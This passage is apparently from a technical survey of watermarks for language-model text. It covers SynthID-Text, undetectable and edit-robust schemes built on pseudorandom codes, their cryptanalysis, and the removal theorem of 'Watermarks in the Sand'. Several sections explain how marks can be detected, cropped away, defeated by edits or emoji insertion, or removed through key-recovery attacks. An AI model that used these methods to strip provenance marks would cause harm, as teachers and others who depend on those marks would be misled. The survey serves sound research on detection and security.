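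There is strong evidence that watermarking does not noticeably reduce the quality of single responses. In a live trial, Google sent a random fraction of Gemini queries to a marked model and an equal number to an unmarked one. Across about 20 million responses, the marked model's share of thumbs-up ratings was 0.01% higher and its share of thumbs-down ratings 0.02% lower. Neither difference was statistically significant. In a smaller test, raters compared marked and unmarked answers to 3,000 questions and showed no significant preference. These comparisons would not reveal a loss of variety between responses, because a user who rates one answer does not see the others.

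The mark also slows generation only slightly. On a 7-billion-weight Gemma model, it increased the time per token from 15.527 to 15.615 milliseconds, or 0.57%. At the same text length, it was easier to detect than Aaronson's rule, particularly when the text had little entropy. But the comparison allowed a false-positive rate of 1%, which would mean 10,000 false alarms among a million human-written essays. The detector can decline to answer when the score is inconclusive.

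Dathathri and colleagues state that Google adopted the watermark for its Gemini chatbots after the trial. Gloaguen and colleagues found no sign of it when they queried Gemini 1.5 Flash through Google's interface for developers, which agrees with Google's account of where it applied the mark. In *Theory and AI Alignment*, based on a talk from October 2025, Aaronson writes that OpenAI never deployed his method, partly because it feared that customers would leave for an unmarked competitor. He considers Google's method extremely similar to his, but writes that Google had given few people access to its detector, so it was of little use to teachers.

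In September 2026, *Explaining SynthID* (Rijo, 2026) still listed text among the content that SynthID marks, along with images, video and audio. Google fully released a SynthID detector the following month. *Google's SynthID AI content detector expands globally* (Romero, 2026) describes it as a detector for images and videos, so it apparently would not help a teacher check an essay.

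## A text watermark proved undetectable

SynthID-Text and similar watermarks leave single replies undistorted, but a user who compares many replies may still detect the watermark. Christ and colleagues designed the first watermark that stays hidden from such a user, whatever prompts the user chooses, and it uses one short key. Their proof assumes only that one-way functions exist.

### The formal definitions

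In the undetectability game, a distinguisher D has access to two systems. The first is always the original model. The second is either the original model again or the marked one, and D has to tell which. D may send any prompts to either system, choosing each one after reading the earlier replies, and knows everything except the secret key. The watermark is undetectable if, for every D that runs in polynomial time, the difference

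|Pr[D answers "marked" when the second system is the original] − Pr[D answers "marked" when it is marked]|

is negligible in the security parameter λ.

The definition of completeness depends on *empirical entropy*, which measures how surprising a particular reply is. If the original model gives reply x to a prompt with probability P(x), the empirical entropy of x is −log₂ P(x) bits. A reply with a probability of 1 in 1,024 therefore has 10 bits of empirical entropy.

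Soundness again means that the detector almost never flags a text fixed independently of the key. Completeness means that, for any prompt, there is only a negligible chance that the marked model gives a reply with at least b(L) bits of empirical entropy and the detector misses it. L is the reply's length, and b(L) is a threshold that depends on the scheme.

Completeness has to refer to the entropy of the particular reply, because a model's average entropy can be high even when most of its replies have almost none. Suppose a model ends its reply immediately 99% of the time and otherwise writes 10,000 random bits. Its average entropy is just over 100 bits, but 99% of its replies are empty and cannot carry a mark.

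Undetectability and soundness hold for every model and every text, so a low-entropy reply can only cause a missed detection. If the owner publishes the key, anyone can find the mark, but the text is still as good for any purpose unrelated to the key.

### One-way and pseudorandom functions

The proof relies on one-way functions, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. The watermark uses a related function, called a pseudorandom function and written F_k, where k is the secret key. It turns any input into a random-looking number, and always gives the same number for the same input. Someone without the key can request its value at any inputs they choose, but cannot efficiently distinguish it from a function whose values were drawn at random. The owner can use the key to recompute every number later.

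Pseudorandom functions exist if and only if one-way functions exist. An undetectable watermark with a short, reusable key requires an assumption of this kind, because an observer with unlimited time could test every possible key against a collection of replies.

### How the sampler writes a marked reply

The construction works on a model that outputs only 0s and 1s. Any language model can be converted to this form by giving each token a binary code. GPT-4's vocabulary of 100,277 tokens needs codes of about 17 bits. The probability that the first bit is 1 is the total probability of all tokens whose codes start with 1. The sampler calculates the probability for each later bit the same way, given the bits before it.

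The sampler then follows four steps:

1. Draw each bit at random from the model's own probabilities, as an unmarked model would.
2. After each bit, add its empirical entropy to a running total. A bit that had a probability of 1/2 adds 1, and a bit that was certain adds nothing.
3. When the total reaches λ, save everything written so far as the seed r.
4. At each later position i, compute u = F_k(r, i), scaled to lie between 0 and 1. If the model gives the next bit probability p of being 1, write 1 when u ≤ p and 0 otherwise.

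For example, if p is 0.9, the sampler writes 1 when u is 0.37 and 0 when u is 0.95.

### Why the replies look unmarked

If u is uniformly random, it falls at or below p with probability p, so step 4 gives each bit exactly the probability the model assigned to it. This argument holds only if every reply uses fresh random numbers. F_k supplies them as long as no two replies have the same seed.

**Example – a seed with too little entropy**

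Suppose the sampler saved the seed after only 10 bits of entropy, so that a prompt led to about 1,000 equally likely seeds. Among 40 replies to that prompt, two would more likely than not share a seed. The sampler would then use the same numbers for both, and they would continue identically to the end. An unmarked model would almost never repeat a long reply like this.

Waiting for λ bits prevents this. Each possible seed then occurs with probability at most 2^-λ, so the chance that a new reply repeats one of t earlier seeds is at most t/2^λ. If λ is 128, the chance of any repeat among a billion replies is below 2 in 10^21.

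A user can't force a repeat by asking the model to begin every reply with the same paragraph. That paragraph would be almost certain, so it would add almost no entropy. The sampler would keep sampling normally until it had collected enough entropy from the text that follows. Schemes that hash a fixed number of earlier tokens lack this protection, because a user can make the same few tokens recur.

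In the full proof, Christ and colleagues first replace F_k with a truly random function, a change no efficient distinguisher can detect. They then show that the marked and original models give identically distributed replies unless a seed repeats.

Gloaguen and colleagues, whose black-box tests detected most of the watermarks they examined, call this scheme a promising starting point for a practical watermark that those tests would not detect.

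### How the detector scores a text

The detector needs the key and the text, but not the prompt or the model. For each bit after the seed, it recomputes u and gives a score of

- ln(1/u) if the bit is 1
- ln(1/(1 − u)) if the bit is 0.

In text written independently of the key, u has nothing to do with the bit, and the score averages 1. In marked text, a 1 appears only when u is at most p. This makes u uniform between 0 and p, and raises the average score to 1 + ln(1/p). Similarly, a 0 scores 1 + ln(1/(1 − p)) on average. Weighting the two cases by their probabilities gives an expected score of

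1 + p·ln(1/p) + (1 − p)·ln(1/(1 − p)).

The last two terms are the entropy of the bit in natural units, where one bit of entropy is about 0.69. The table shows how quickly the evidence shrinks as the model becomes more certain. The last column shows how many bits it takes for the expected total to exceed that of unmarked text by ten standard deviations.

| Probability p | Average score, unmarked | Average score, marked | Bits needed |
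|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.69 | about 210 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 1.33 | about 950 |
| 0.99 | 1 | 1.06 | about 31,900 |

The total score of n unmarked bits has a standard deviation of √n, while the gap grows in proportion to n times the entropy per bit. The text length needed for detection therefore grows with the inverse square of the entropy per bit, as it does with Aaronson's original test for his scheme. *Refined Detection for Gumbel Watermarking* (Lattimore, 2026) proposes a more efficient test for that scheme.

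The detector has no record of where the seed ends, so it tries every possible opening stretch as the seed and scores the remaining n bits. It flags the text if any of these scores exceeds n + λ√n. For an independent text of L bits, the probability of a false alarm is provably at most L × (4/5)^λ. With λ = 128 and a text of 1,000 tokens, this bound is below one in 100 million.

### How much entropy detection needs

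The gap between marked and unmarked scores must exceed λ√n, so the entropy must grow at least as fast as λ√L. Christ and colleagues prove that about 5.8 × λ√L bits are enough, a figure that allows for the entropy used up by the seed and for random variation in the score.

**Example – the length of a detectable text**

Suppose each token takes 17 binary digits to encode and carries 2 bits of entropy on average. The theorem then guarantees detection only for texts of at least about 2.3 million tokens when λ is 128, or about 36,000 tokens when λ is 16.

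The text must be so long partly because λ sets both the entropy of the seed and the detection threshold. If an owner kept a 128-bit seed but lowered the threshold to ten standard deviations, about 1,600 tokens would usually be enough. If the detector also ignored stretches shorter than 100 bits, the false-alarm rate would stay below one in a billion.

Shorter binary codes for common tokens would reduce these lengths further, because L would be smaller for the same entropy.

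Christ and colleagues also describe a simpler scheme whose entropy requirement doesn't grow with the length of the text. Whenever a reply has more than 6λ bits of empirical entropy, the sampler redraws it until the pseudorandom function of the whole reply gives b zeros in a row, which the detector then checks for. The false-alarm rate is 2^-b, but the sampler needs about 2^b attempts, so a rate of one in a million would take about a million attempts per reply. They leave open whether an efficient and sound scheme can also avoid the √L factor.

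### Why a nearly determined answer cannot carry the mark

The Gettysburg Address can't carry a watermark because it has only one correct wording. If a prompt has only eight possible replies, they can't carry one either, whatever the watermark's design. A detector that almost never flags unmarked text will almost certainly flag none of the eight, and a user would notice if the marked model gave any other reply.

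Christ and colleagues prove a general version of this. At most 2^t replies to a prompt have t bits of empirical entropy or less. A distinguisher can therefore request enough replies to measure how often each one appears, and compare the frequencies with those of the original model. If a sound scheme marks a noticeable share of these low-entropy replies, the comparison reveals the watermark. The number of requests grows exponentially with t, so the test is practical when t is 10 but not when t is 128.

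### Cropping and editing

The basic scheme uses the opening of the text as its seed, which is about 64 tokens long when λ is 128 and each token carries 2 bits of entropy. Deleting the first sentence, or changing one word in it, gives the detector the wrong seed, so it finds no evidence of the watermark.

A second version survives cropping by renewing the seed. Once a marked stretch has enough entropy to be detectable, the sampler uses that stretch as the seed for the next one. Any excerpt with about 11.5 × λ√L bits of empirical entropy, where L is now the excerpt's length, must contain two complete consecutive stretches. The detector uses the first as the seed and finds the mark in the second.

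In the 2023 pseudocode, the sampler numbers positions from the start of the reply, so the detector can't determine those numbers if it has only an excerpt. This version works if both algorithms count from the end of the current seed instead.

Scattered edits still defeat this version. Changing one token in a stretch makes it unusable as a seed, so a user who changes a word in every stretch leaves the detector with no usable seeds. Inserting or deleting a token also shifts the positions of all later tokens. Later schemes, covered in the next section, tolerate such edits.

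### Speed and practical use

In *Publicly-Detectable Watermarking for Language Models*, Fairoze and colleagues measured the speed of the basic version on Mistral 7B, an open model with about 7 billion weights. Generating text one bit at a time took about as long with the watermark as without it, so nearly all the slowdown came from converting tokens to bits. Their own scheme, which uses digital signatures, generated text about twice as fast.

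Detection was the slower part. Trying every possible seed takes time proportional to the square of the text's length, and checking one text took between 10 and 10,000 seconds. Neither implementation was optimised, so these times don't show how fast the scheme could be.

The test also used λ = 16, which is too low for real use. At that setting, the chance that at least two of 300 replies to the same prompt share a seed is up to about 50%.

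GPT-4 Turbo rated 250 completions for each setting on a scale from 0 to 100. Marked and unmarked text both averaged between 27 and 40, and neither scored clearly higher. This agrees with the proof, although a noisy rating would miss small differences.

Researchers disagree somewhat about whether a guarantee this strong is worth its drawbacks. Fairoze and colleagues report that *Mark My Words* concluded even distortion-freeness is too strict for practice, based on quality ratings by a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, but they reply that a more capable judge might detect damage this model missed. Wang and Shang (2025), in *Watermarks for Language Models via Probabilistic Automata*, consider none of the existing undetectable schemes practical yet. They propose a fast scheme for practical use and a theoretical one with a proof of undetectability.

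### Robust marks for low-entropy text

The scheme by Christ and colleagues works on text with very little entropy per token if the text is long and large blocks of it stay unchanged. Later undetectable schemes tolerate scattered edits but need more entropy. They generally need a fixed share of the tokens to each have entropy that grows with the logarithm of the vocabulary size or of the security parameter.

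Mazor, Morgan and Pass (2026), in *Can we Watermark Low-Entropy LLM Outputs?*, reduce this to one bit, whatever the size of the vocabulary. Their sampler hides a secret string of random-looking bits in the text, one bit per token:

1. Use a secret hash function to assign every token in the vocabulary a 0 or a 1.
2. Draw two candidate tokens independently from the model's probabilities.
3. If the candidates have different values, write the one that matches the next secret bit. If they have the same value, choose between them at random.

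This resembles one round of SynthID-Text's tournament, except that the secret bit decides which value wins. The bit looks like a fair coin flip to anyone without the key, so each candidate appears equally likely to win and the token keeps its original probability.

When a token has at least one bit of empirical entropy, its probability is at most 1/2. The two candidates are then different tokens at least half the time, and different tokens have different values half the time. The sampler can therefore choose the right value at least 1/4 of the time. In the remaining cases it is right by chance half the time, so overall it is right at least 1/4 + 3/8 = 5/8 of the time, compared with 1/2 for guessing.

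The secret string comes from an error-correcting code whose strings can be recognised even when many of their bits are wrong. The watermark survives random replacement of almost half the tokens, if a fixed share of the tokens in a long enough stretch have one bit of entropy each. The proof assumes that a standard problem about noisy equations is hard even for algorithms that run for more than polynomial time.

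Tolerating a large share of random deletions as well requires an extra assumption, either that a stronger code exists or that the errors are spread randomly through the text. Mazor and colleagues consider the second assumption unrealistic for most natural language, because common phrases make some tokens much more predictable than others.

### Many users and repeated prompts

The completeness guarantee above covers one reply to one fixed prompt, but real users revise their prompts and combine passages from several replies. Cohen and colleagues show that a guarantee for single replies doesn't generally extend to such use. They prove that it does for the scheme by Christ and colleagues, where a text is still detectable if it contains a long enough unchanged block from any of the replies.

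They also extend undetectable schemes to identify which user generated a text. This could, for example, help investigators trace a romance scammer's account from the messages the victim received. Giving every user a separate key would work, but the detector would have to try them all, and ChatGPT reportedly had more than 180 million monthly users at the time.

Each user receives an identity number written in binary. The owner creates two keys for each binary digit, one for 0 and one for 1, and marks different blocks of the user's text with the keys that match the digits of their number. For 180 million users, 28 digits are enough, so the detector tries 56 keys.

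Tracing needs much more text than detection. A single block of 1,500 tokens is enough to show that the text came from the model. If each block carries a randomly chosen digit, tracing needs about 220 blocks for a 99% chance that all 28 digits appear. That is about 330,000 tokens, longer than most novels.

Several users might also combine their replies so that the digits are a mixture of their identity numbers. Cohen and colleagues address this with fingerprinting codes, which film distributors can use to trace leaked copies. With these codes, the owner can identify at least one colluder and, except with negligible probability, accuses no innocent user. The number of blocks needed grows slightly faster than the square of the number of colluders, and the owner has to check each user in turn.

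## Undetectable text watermarks that survive edits

The watermark by Christ, Gunn and Zamir disappears if a user changes one word in every stretch of text. Christ and Gunn (2024), in *Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes*, designed the first undetectable watermark that tolerates such changes throughout a text. The sampler hides a string of bits in the model's random choices, and the detector can recognise the string even when many of its bits are wrong.

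### Codes that look random

An error-correcting code adds redundancy to a message so that a receiver can recover it from a damaged copy. The simplest code repeats every bit, for example turning the message 010 into the codeword 000111000. The receiver then takes a majority vote in each group of three. The code's rate is the number of message bits divided by the number of codeword bits, here 1/3.

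Anyone can spot these codewords, because random strings rarely consist of triples. A *pseudorandom code* has to hide its structure from everyone except the holder of a decoding key. It has three properties:

- **Pseudorandomness:** without the key, no efficient observer can tell codewords from fresh random strings, however many they request.
- **Robustness:** with the key, the decoder recovers the message after a bounded amount of damage.
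- **Soundness:** a string fixed independently of the key almost never decodes to a message.

A yes-or-no watermark needs a code with only one message, "marked", which can have a huge number of codewords. Christ and Gunn call this a zero-bit code. In a public-key code, anyone can make codewords, but only the holder of the secret key can recognise them.

Earlier watermarks that hash the preceding text already contain a weak code of this kind. Each bit depends on the ℓ bits before it, so one wrong bit spoils the next ℓ comparisons, and the code tolerates only error rates well below 1/ℓ. When ℓ is 128, that is less than 1%. A smaller ℓ lets the code tolerate more errors, but repeated stretches of text then reveal the watermark sooner.

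### How text carries a codeword

Suppose a model writes one bit at a time and gives the next bit probability p of being 1. The sampler looks up the codeword bit x for that position. If x is 1, it raises the probability to p + min(p, 1 − p). If x is 0, it lowers the probability to p − min(p, 1 − p).

For example, if p is 30%, the probability becomes 60% or 0%, depending on x. The average is still 30%, so the text keeps its original distribution as long as x looks like a fair coin flip. Anyone who could notice the watermark could therefore tell codewords from random strings.

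The text bit matches x with probability 1/2 + min(p, 1 − p). The two always match when p is 1/2, match 60% of the time when p is 0.9, and match only by chance when the model is certain. The text is therefore a copy of the codeword with some errors, and the detector decodes it without the prompt or the model.

Each response can use a fresh codeword, because all codewords share the same hidden structure. The detector checks for that one structure, however many responses the model has written. In the scheme by Kuditipudi and colleagues, by contrast, the random numbers must either repeat or come from a longer list that the detector has to search.

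Long responses contain several codewords in a row, so the watermark can be detected in a cropped excerpt if it includes one complete codeword with enough entropy. The sampler combines each codeword with its own secret random mask. An earlier version of the paper lacked these masks, and its proof did not account for the fact that errors in one block could depend on codewords in previous blocks.

### Hidden parity checks

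A parity check is a rule about a few positions in a string, such as "bits 4, 19 and 112 contain an even number of 1s". The secret key is a list of r checks, each on t randomly chosen positions out of n. The public key contains a matrix for generating strings that obey every check. To make a codeword, the sampler picks one of these strings at random and flips a small share of its bits.

A random string in the key determines whether each check requires an even or an odd number of 1s. Text written independently of the key therefore satisfies about half the checks. If every check required an even number, a string of zeros would always cause a false alarm.

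In a damaged codeword, a check still holds if an even number of its bits are wrong. When each bit is wrong with probability q, this happens with probability

1/2 + (1 − 2q)^t / 2.

**Example – 1,000 checks on 7 bits each**

If 10% of the bits are wrong, each check holds with probability 1/2 + 0.8^7/2, or about 0.605. Out of 1,000 independent checks, about 605 should hold, compared with about 500 for unmarked text. The standard deviation for unmarked text is √(1,000 × 0.5 × 0.5), or about 15.8, so the gap is 6.6 standard deviations. Unmarked text would score this high about once in 60 billion cases.

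The formal detector would still miss this text, because it requires a share of more than 1/2 + r^(−1/4), or at least 678 of 1,000 checks. The expected share exceeds that threshold only with about 8,300 or more checks. The threshold suits a proof about very long codewords, and an owner could choose a lower one.

The evidence shrinks quickly as errors increase. The table shows how many checks it takes to reach the same gap of 6.6 standard deviations.

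| Bits wrong | 3-bit checks that hold | 3-bit checks needed | 7-bit checks that hold | 7-bit checks needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 75.6% | 170 | 60.5% | 1,000 |
| 20% | 60.8% | 940 | 51.4% | 56,000 |
| 30% | 53.2% | 10,700 | 50.1% | 16.4 million |

Short checks tolerate more errors but are easier to guess. If t stayed fixed as n grew, an attacker could try every possible check in polynomial time. Christ and Gunn therefore let t grow in proportion to log n, about the largest size that still allows decoding at a constant error rate.

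The number of checks also determines how much text the watermark needs, because r can be at most 0.99n. The result depends heavily on how the sampler converts tokens to bits.

**Example – one bit per token or 17**

Suppose a model always chooses among four equally likely tokens, so each token carries 2 bits of entropy. If the watermark assigns every token in the vocabulary a random 0 or 1, the text disagrees with the codeword in about 19% of positions on average. If the sampler also flips 10% of the codeword's bits and a user's edits flip another 10%, the total error rate is 30%. With 3-bit checks, a codeword of about 10,800 tokens is enough.

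The other option is to write each token as 17 binary digits. At best, two of the digits are equally likely to be 0 or 1 and the other 15 are certain, so 44% of the digits are wrong before any flips or edits. The same flips and edits raise the total to 46%, and detection then takes about 240 million checks, or 14 million tokens.

Both encodings appear in the paper by Christ and Gunn. The low-entropy scheme by Mazor and colleagues also hides one bit per token.

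### Learning parity with noise and planted XOR

The proof of pseudorandomness relies on unproved assumptions that are more specific than the existence of one-way functions.

*Learning parity with noise* (LPN) concerns a secret string of g bits. An observer sees many random sets of positions in the string and, for each set, whether the bits at those positions include an even or odd number of 1s. A constant share of these answers, such as 10%, are wrong. If they were all right, the observer could find the secret by solving simultaneous equations. Under the LPN assumption, no efficient algorithm can even tell the answers from coin flips when they contain these errors. The sampler deliberately flips some bits of each codeword because the assumption requires such errors.

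In LPN, the selections are completely random, but the public key has to generate strings that obey the hidden checks. The *planted XOR* assumption covers this difference. Under this assumption, no efficient algorithm can tell a random matrix of 0s and 1s from one in which about log n secretly chosen rows cancel out, meaning that every column has an even number of 1s across those rows. Christ and Gunn prove that if planting one such relation is undetectable, planting many is too.

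The scheme is undetectable if either of these conditions is true:

- LPN and planted XOR are both hard for polynomial-time algorithms.
- LPN is *subexponentially* hard, meaning that no attack on a g-bit secret runs in 2^O(√g) steps.

The second condition removes the need for planted XOR. If the public matrix has only g columns, where g is about log² n, it is almost perfectly random despite the hidden checks. But the LPN secret then has only about g bits, and a polynomial-time attacker can take 2^O(√g) steps to find it.

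Planted XOR is the less tested assumption. Christ and Gunn originally used a version that an anonymous reviewer pointed out was false, and they repaired the scheme by using a narrower matrix. In *New constructions of pseudorandom codes*, Ghentiyala and Guruswami (2025) call planted XOR the construction's most critical vulnerability. They show that a version in which the rows only nearly cancel is enough if LPN remains hard with a lower noise rate.

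They also prove that one kind of pseudorandom code needs no assumption except that the observer has limited memory. For n-bit codewords, the limit is slightly below n^1.5 bits. They do not expect this code to be practical for watermarking generative models, most of which use more memory than that.

One-way functions are enough to build a pseudorandom code if the error rate it tolerates shrinks towards zero as the codeword grows. Tolerating a constant error rate is much harder. *Improved Pseudorandom Codes from Permuted Puzzles* (Christ, Golowich and colleagues, 2025) reports that two recent papers show no general-purpose ("black-box") construction can do this from standard tools such as public-key encryption.

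The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October 2026 does not directly undermine LPN. The hypothesis concerned the hardest cases of the logic problem 3-SAT, while LPN concerns randomly drawn equations. Christ and Gunn also do not assume the hypothesis. None of the papers on pseudorandom codes discussed here links the hypothesis to LPN, although nearly all of them predate the refutation.

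A simple translation of LPN into 3-SAT does not give a useful attack either. Each equation involves about g/2 secret bits and must be split into short pieces, so a formula for about g equations has on the order of g² variables. The refutation guarantees only that some algorithm solves 3-SAT with N variables in 2^o(N) steps. When N is about g², that guarantee is no better than trying all 2^g secrets. A much faster 3-SAT algorithm or a more compact translation could make the attack useful.

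### What Christ and Gunn prove

The guarantee for the code itself is stronger than the guarantees for text:

- **The code** tolerates any constant share of substitutions below 1/2. An adversary may place them in any pattern, but without knowing the key.
- **Text with substitutions** stays detectable after random bit flips at any constant rate below 1/2, if it has enough entropy.
- **Text with deletions** stays detectable after random deletions at any constant rate below 100%, combined with random flips below 50%. The text must also have its entropy spread out and not repeat too many words.

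"Any rate" means the owner can choose a code for each rate. Higher rates need longer codewords and more entropy. For example, if edits flip 10% of the bits and the text has slightly more than 0.4 bits of entropy per binary digit, the proof requires a code that tolerates errors of up to 49.6%.

Deletions are difficult to handle because they shift every later bit. Christ and Gunn therefore replace each codeword bit with a random block of m bits whose majority equals that bit. After random deletions, the detector divides the remaining text into equal blocks and takes the majority of each. These blocks line up only roughly with the original ones, but enough of the majorities are right for the detector to decode the underlying code.

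This protects against a user who asks the model to insert emojis at random and then deletes them, an attack that defeated earlier undetectable schemes. However, the proof requires very long text, because m must grow at least as fast as n·log⁶ n. If n is 1,000, that is about a billion bits for each bit of the codeword, ignoring constants.

These guarantees do not cover an adversary who learns about the key by submitting texts to the detector. Lin and colleagues, whose signed watermarks use pseudorandom codes, describe a later result that covers this adversary for error rates below 1/4, assuming that LPN is subexponentially hard.

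### From random errors to deliberate edits

Golowich and Moitra (2024) designed the first undetectable watermark that tolerates a constant fraction of insertions, deletions and substitutions chosen by an adversary. This matters because people who rewrite a text do not delete words at random.

*Edit Distance Robust Watermarks via Indexing Pseudorandom Codes* (2024) uses a code in which each symbol of the text represents a position in an underlying codeword. The detector can collect these positions wherever the symbols appear, so inserting or deleting one symbol does not disrupt the rest. Part of the proof shows that the string rebuilt from an edited text is almost always closer to the original than a random string would be.

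Naming a position requires a large alphabet, whose size grows polynomially with the security parameter, so each token needs a lot of entropy. Christ, Golowich and colleagues consider this unrealistic because ordinary text has only about one bit of entropy per word.

Their own construction, from December 2025, works with a binary alphabet. It starts from Reed–Solomon codes, which treat a message as a polynomial and list the polynomial's values at many points. The encoder then hides the code's structure in three ways:

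1. Rearrange the positions in a secret order.
2. Relabel the symbols at each position with a separate secret substitution.
3. Replace a constant share of the symbols with random ones.

The *permuted codes conjecture* states that noisy codewords look random once their positions are secretly permuted. It applies to linear codes whose shortest parity check involves at least a fixed power of n positions, where n is the codeword length. This avoids a weakness in earlier pseudorandom codes, which hide structures of about log n positions. An attacker can search for those in roughly n^(log n) steps, more than polynomial but far less than exponential. Christ and colleagues consider it plausible that permuted codes resist even subexponential-time attacks.

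The conjecture is new, so the evidence for it is limited. It follows from an earlier conjecture about "permuted puzzles", which cryptographers used to design private database searches. Over an alphabet of fixed size, a number of codewords proportional to log n provably looks random even to an observer with unlimited computing power, but a watermark needs any polynomial number of codewords to look random. All three steps are necessary, because leaving out any one makes some codes distinguishable from random strings.

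If the conjecture holds, the code tolerates a constant fraction of edits by an adversary who has unlimited computing power and knows the detection key. Under a slightly different version of the conjecture, a similar result holds for text with any constant entropy α per token. The guaranteed edit rate is proportional to α^7, ignoring logarithmic factors, so halving the entropy reduces that rate by a factor of about 128.

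The encoder needs the secret rearrangement, so this code cannot have a public encoding key. *High-Rate Public-Key Pseudorandom Codes for Edit Errors* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the first binary public-key code that tolerates adversarial edits. It uses a random mapping that stretches a string by repeating some of its bits. With constant probability, k edits to the original string cause only about k² substitutions in the stretched one, which a code that tolerates substitutions can then correct.

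This method tolerates fewer edits. The number can grow as n^(1−c), where n is the codeword's length and c is any constant above 0, so the tolerated share shrinks as the codeword gets longer. If c is 1/2 and n is a million, the method tolerates 1,000 edits, or 0.1%, ignoring constant factors.

Huang and colleagues also raise the rate, so that a codeword can carry a long message. They achieve rates close to 1/2 with a binary alphabet and close to 1 with a larger alphabet of constant size.

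The table compares these codes. "Standard" means Christ and Gunn's assumption that either LPN is subexponentially hard or LPN and planted XOR are both hard.

| Code | Alphabet | Errors tolerated | Assumption | Encoding key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christ and Gunn | binary | any share of substitutions below 1/2; random deletions | standard | public |
| Ghentiyala and Guruswami | binary | any share of substitutions below 1/2 | LPN and a weaker planted XOR | public |
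| Golowich and Moitra | grows with the security parameter | constant share of adversarial edits | local weak pseudorandom functions | disputed |
| Christ and colleagues, permuted codes | binary | constant share of adversarial edits, even with the key | permuted codes conjecture | secret |
| Huang and colleagues, small alphabet | binary or larger constant size | up to n^(1−c) adversarial edits | standard | public |
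| Huang and colleagues, large alphabet | grows with the security parameter | constant share of adversarial edits | local weak pseudorandom functions | public |

A local weak pseudorandom function looks random on randomly chosen inputs, although each output depends on only a few input bits. Golowich and Moitra base a code on such functions. Ghentiyala and Guruswami describe this code as secret-key, but Huang and colleagues list it as public-key. Huang and colleagues also give two different assumptions for their own large-alphabet code. Their comparison of codes lists the standard assumption, but the table here uses the one in their statement of the result.

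If an owner wants others to run the detector, an adversary may learn the detection key. *Attribute-based Undetectable Watermarking for Generative AI Models* (Huang, Raffel and colleagues, 2026) proposes keys that work only on certain kinds of text. For example, a conference could give each area chair a key for papers in their own subject, and texts on other subjects would still look unmarked to that chair. The scheme uses pseudorandom codes and assumes prompts that produce high-entropy output.

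All these guarantees limit how much the adversary can edit. None of them covers unlimited rewriting.

### Security at realistic lengths

The proofs do not show how much computation an attack on a text of a few thousand tokens would need, and Christ and Gunn do not recommend specific parameters. In *Cryptanalysis of LDPC-Based Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) chose realistic parameters and estimated the computation needed to attack the parity-check code. They studied both the text watermark and an image watermark that uses the same code.

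For text, they assumed at most 4,096 tokens of 32 bits each, or about 131,000 bits, and checks on 3 to 14 bits. For images, they assumed about 16,000 bits and checks on 3 to 7 bits.

| Property attacked | Text | Images |
|---|---|---|
| Undetectability, by recovering part of the key | fewer than 2^128 operations | fewer than 2^46 operations |
| Undetectability, using weak keys | nearly every key is weak with 3- or 4-bit checks | nearly every key is weak with 3-bit checks |
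| Robustness | at most 2^75 operations | fewer than 2^60 operations |

Cryptographers commonly aim for schemes that take at least 2^128 operations to break. A computer performing 10^15 operations per second would take about 14 months to perform 2^75 operations, and about 10^16 years for 2^128. In some settings, detecting the watermark takes only about 2^22 operations, or 4 million.

These results show that the proofs guarantee little at the codeword lengths people would use. They do not refute the proofs, because the assumptions may still hold for much longer codewords.

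Wang and colleagues also ran the two attacks on undetectability against a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model writing 1,024 tokens at a time. With 3-bit checks, they always recovered part of the key, and then recognised 61% of marked texts with no false alarms. With the attack on weak keys, they recognised every marked text. They removed the mark from up to 96% of images but did not test removal on text.

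The text in these tests was nearly unreadable. Text generated at normal settings had too little entropy for even the owner's detector to find the watermark, so the researchers raised the temperature, which makes unlikely tokens more common. The detector found nothing at temperatures of 1.0 and 1.2. At 1.4 it found the watermark in 60% of texts, but the model often mixed languages. The attacks used a temperature of 1.8.

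This result depends partly on the encoding, which used 18 bits per token. Assigning one bit to each token would make the watermark easier for the owner to detect, as in the earlier example. But the codeword would then have only one bit per token of text, and short codewords are easier to attack.

The researchers propose different fixes for the three attacks:

- **Partial key recovery:** use longer codewords and checks on more bits. Larger checks tolerate fewer errors, so this makes the mark less robust.
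- **Weak keys:** choose the secret checks first and compute the public matrix from them. This makes weak keys negligibly rare, but the time to generate a key grows with n³ instead of n².
- **Removal:** use codewords of more than 2^24 bits, or about 17 million. At 32 bits per token that is over 500,000 tokens, 16 times the longest output the researchers considered available.

The weak keys come from a simplified procedure that Christ and Gunn use to explain one of their proofs. Their formal construction chooses the checks first, so this attack affects the simplified version, not the main theorem. The length needed to prevent removal is a more serious obstacle, and the researchers conclude that current text watermarks of this kind cannot reach the 2^128 level.

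Most of the same team have since proposed an alternative in *Confidential Error-Correcting Codes* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026). They encode a fresh random number with each message and use it to mask the message with a pseudorandom function. They report much stronger security than pseudorandom codes at practical lengths. However, their stated goal is to keep the hidden message confidential, while an undetectable watermark also has to hide that a message exists.

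## When a text watermark can always be removed

Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023) prove in *Watermarks in the Sand* that, under two assumptions, an adversary who may rewrite a marked text without limit can remove any text watermark without lowering the quality of the text. The adversary doesn't need to know the key or the kind of watermark.

### Strong and weak watermarks

A watermark is *strong* if no efficient adversary can remove it without a significant loss of quality. It is *weak* if it resists only a stated set of changes, such as replacing up to 10% of the tokens. At a minimum, a weak watermark survives copying and pasting. Zhang and colleagues consider weak watermarks useful for keeping machine-written text out of training data, or for catching people who make little effort to hide the text's origin.

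Zhang and colleagues measure quality with a score Q(x, y) between 0 and 1 for how well an answer y meets a prompt x. The score doesn't measure how similar the answer is to the marked text, so the remover may change names, examples and arguments as well as wording. For example, a student who wants to hide the origin of an essay doesn't need a paraphrase of it, only an essay that would get the same grade.

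An attack succeeds if the detector finds no mark in the new answer y′ and Q(x, y′) is at least Q(x, y). The theorem is interesting only if the remover is weaker than the marked model, because someone with an equally good unmarked model could ask it for a fresh answer.

### The theorem and its two assumptions

The theorem makes two assumptions about the remover:

- **Judging quality.** The remover can compute Q for any answer.
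- **Making random changes.** The remover can make small random changes to an answer. From any answer, a change keeps the quality at least as high with probability at least ε_pert. A long enough series of these changes can lead from any good answer to any other without passing through a worse one.

The changes define a random walk in which each step goes from one good answer to another. If the walk is also not locked into a fixed cycle, it settles into a *stationary distribution*, meaning that the probability of being at each answer no longer depends on where the walk started. The *mixing time* t is the number of steps the walk takes to get within a small error ε_dist of this distribution.

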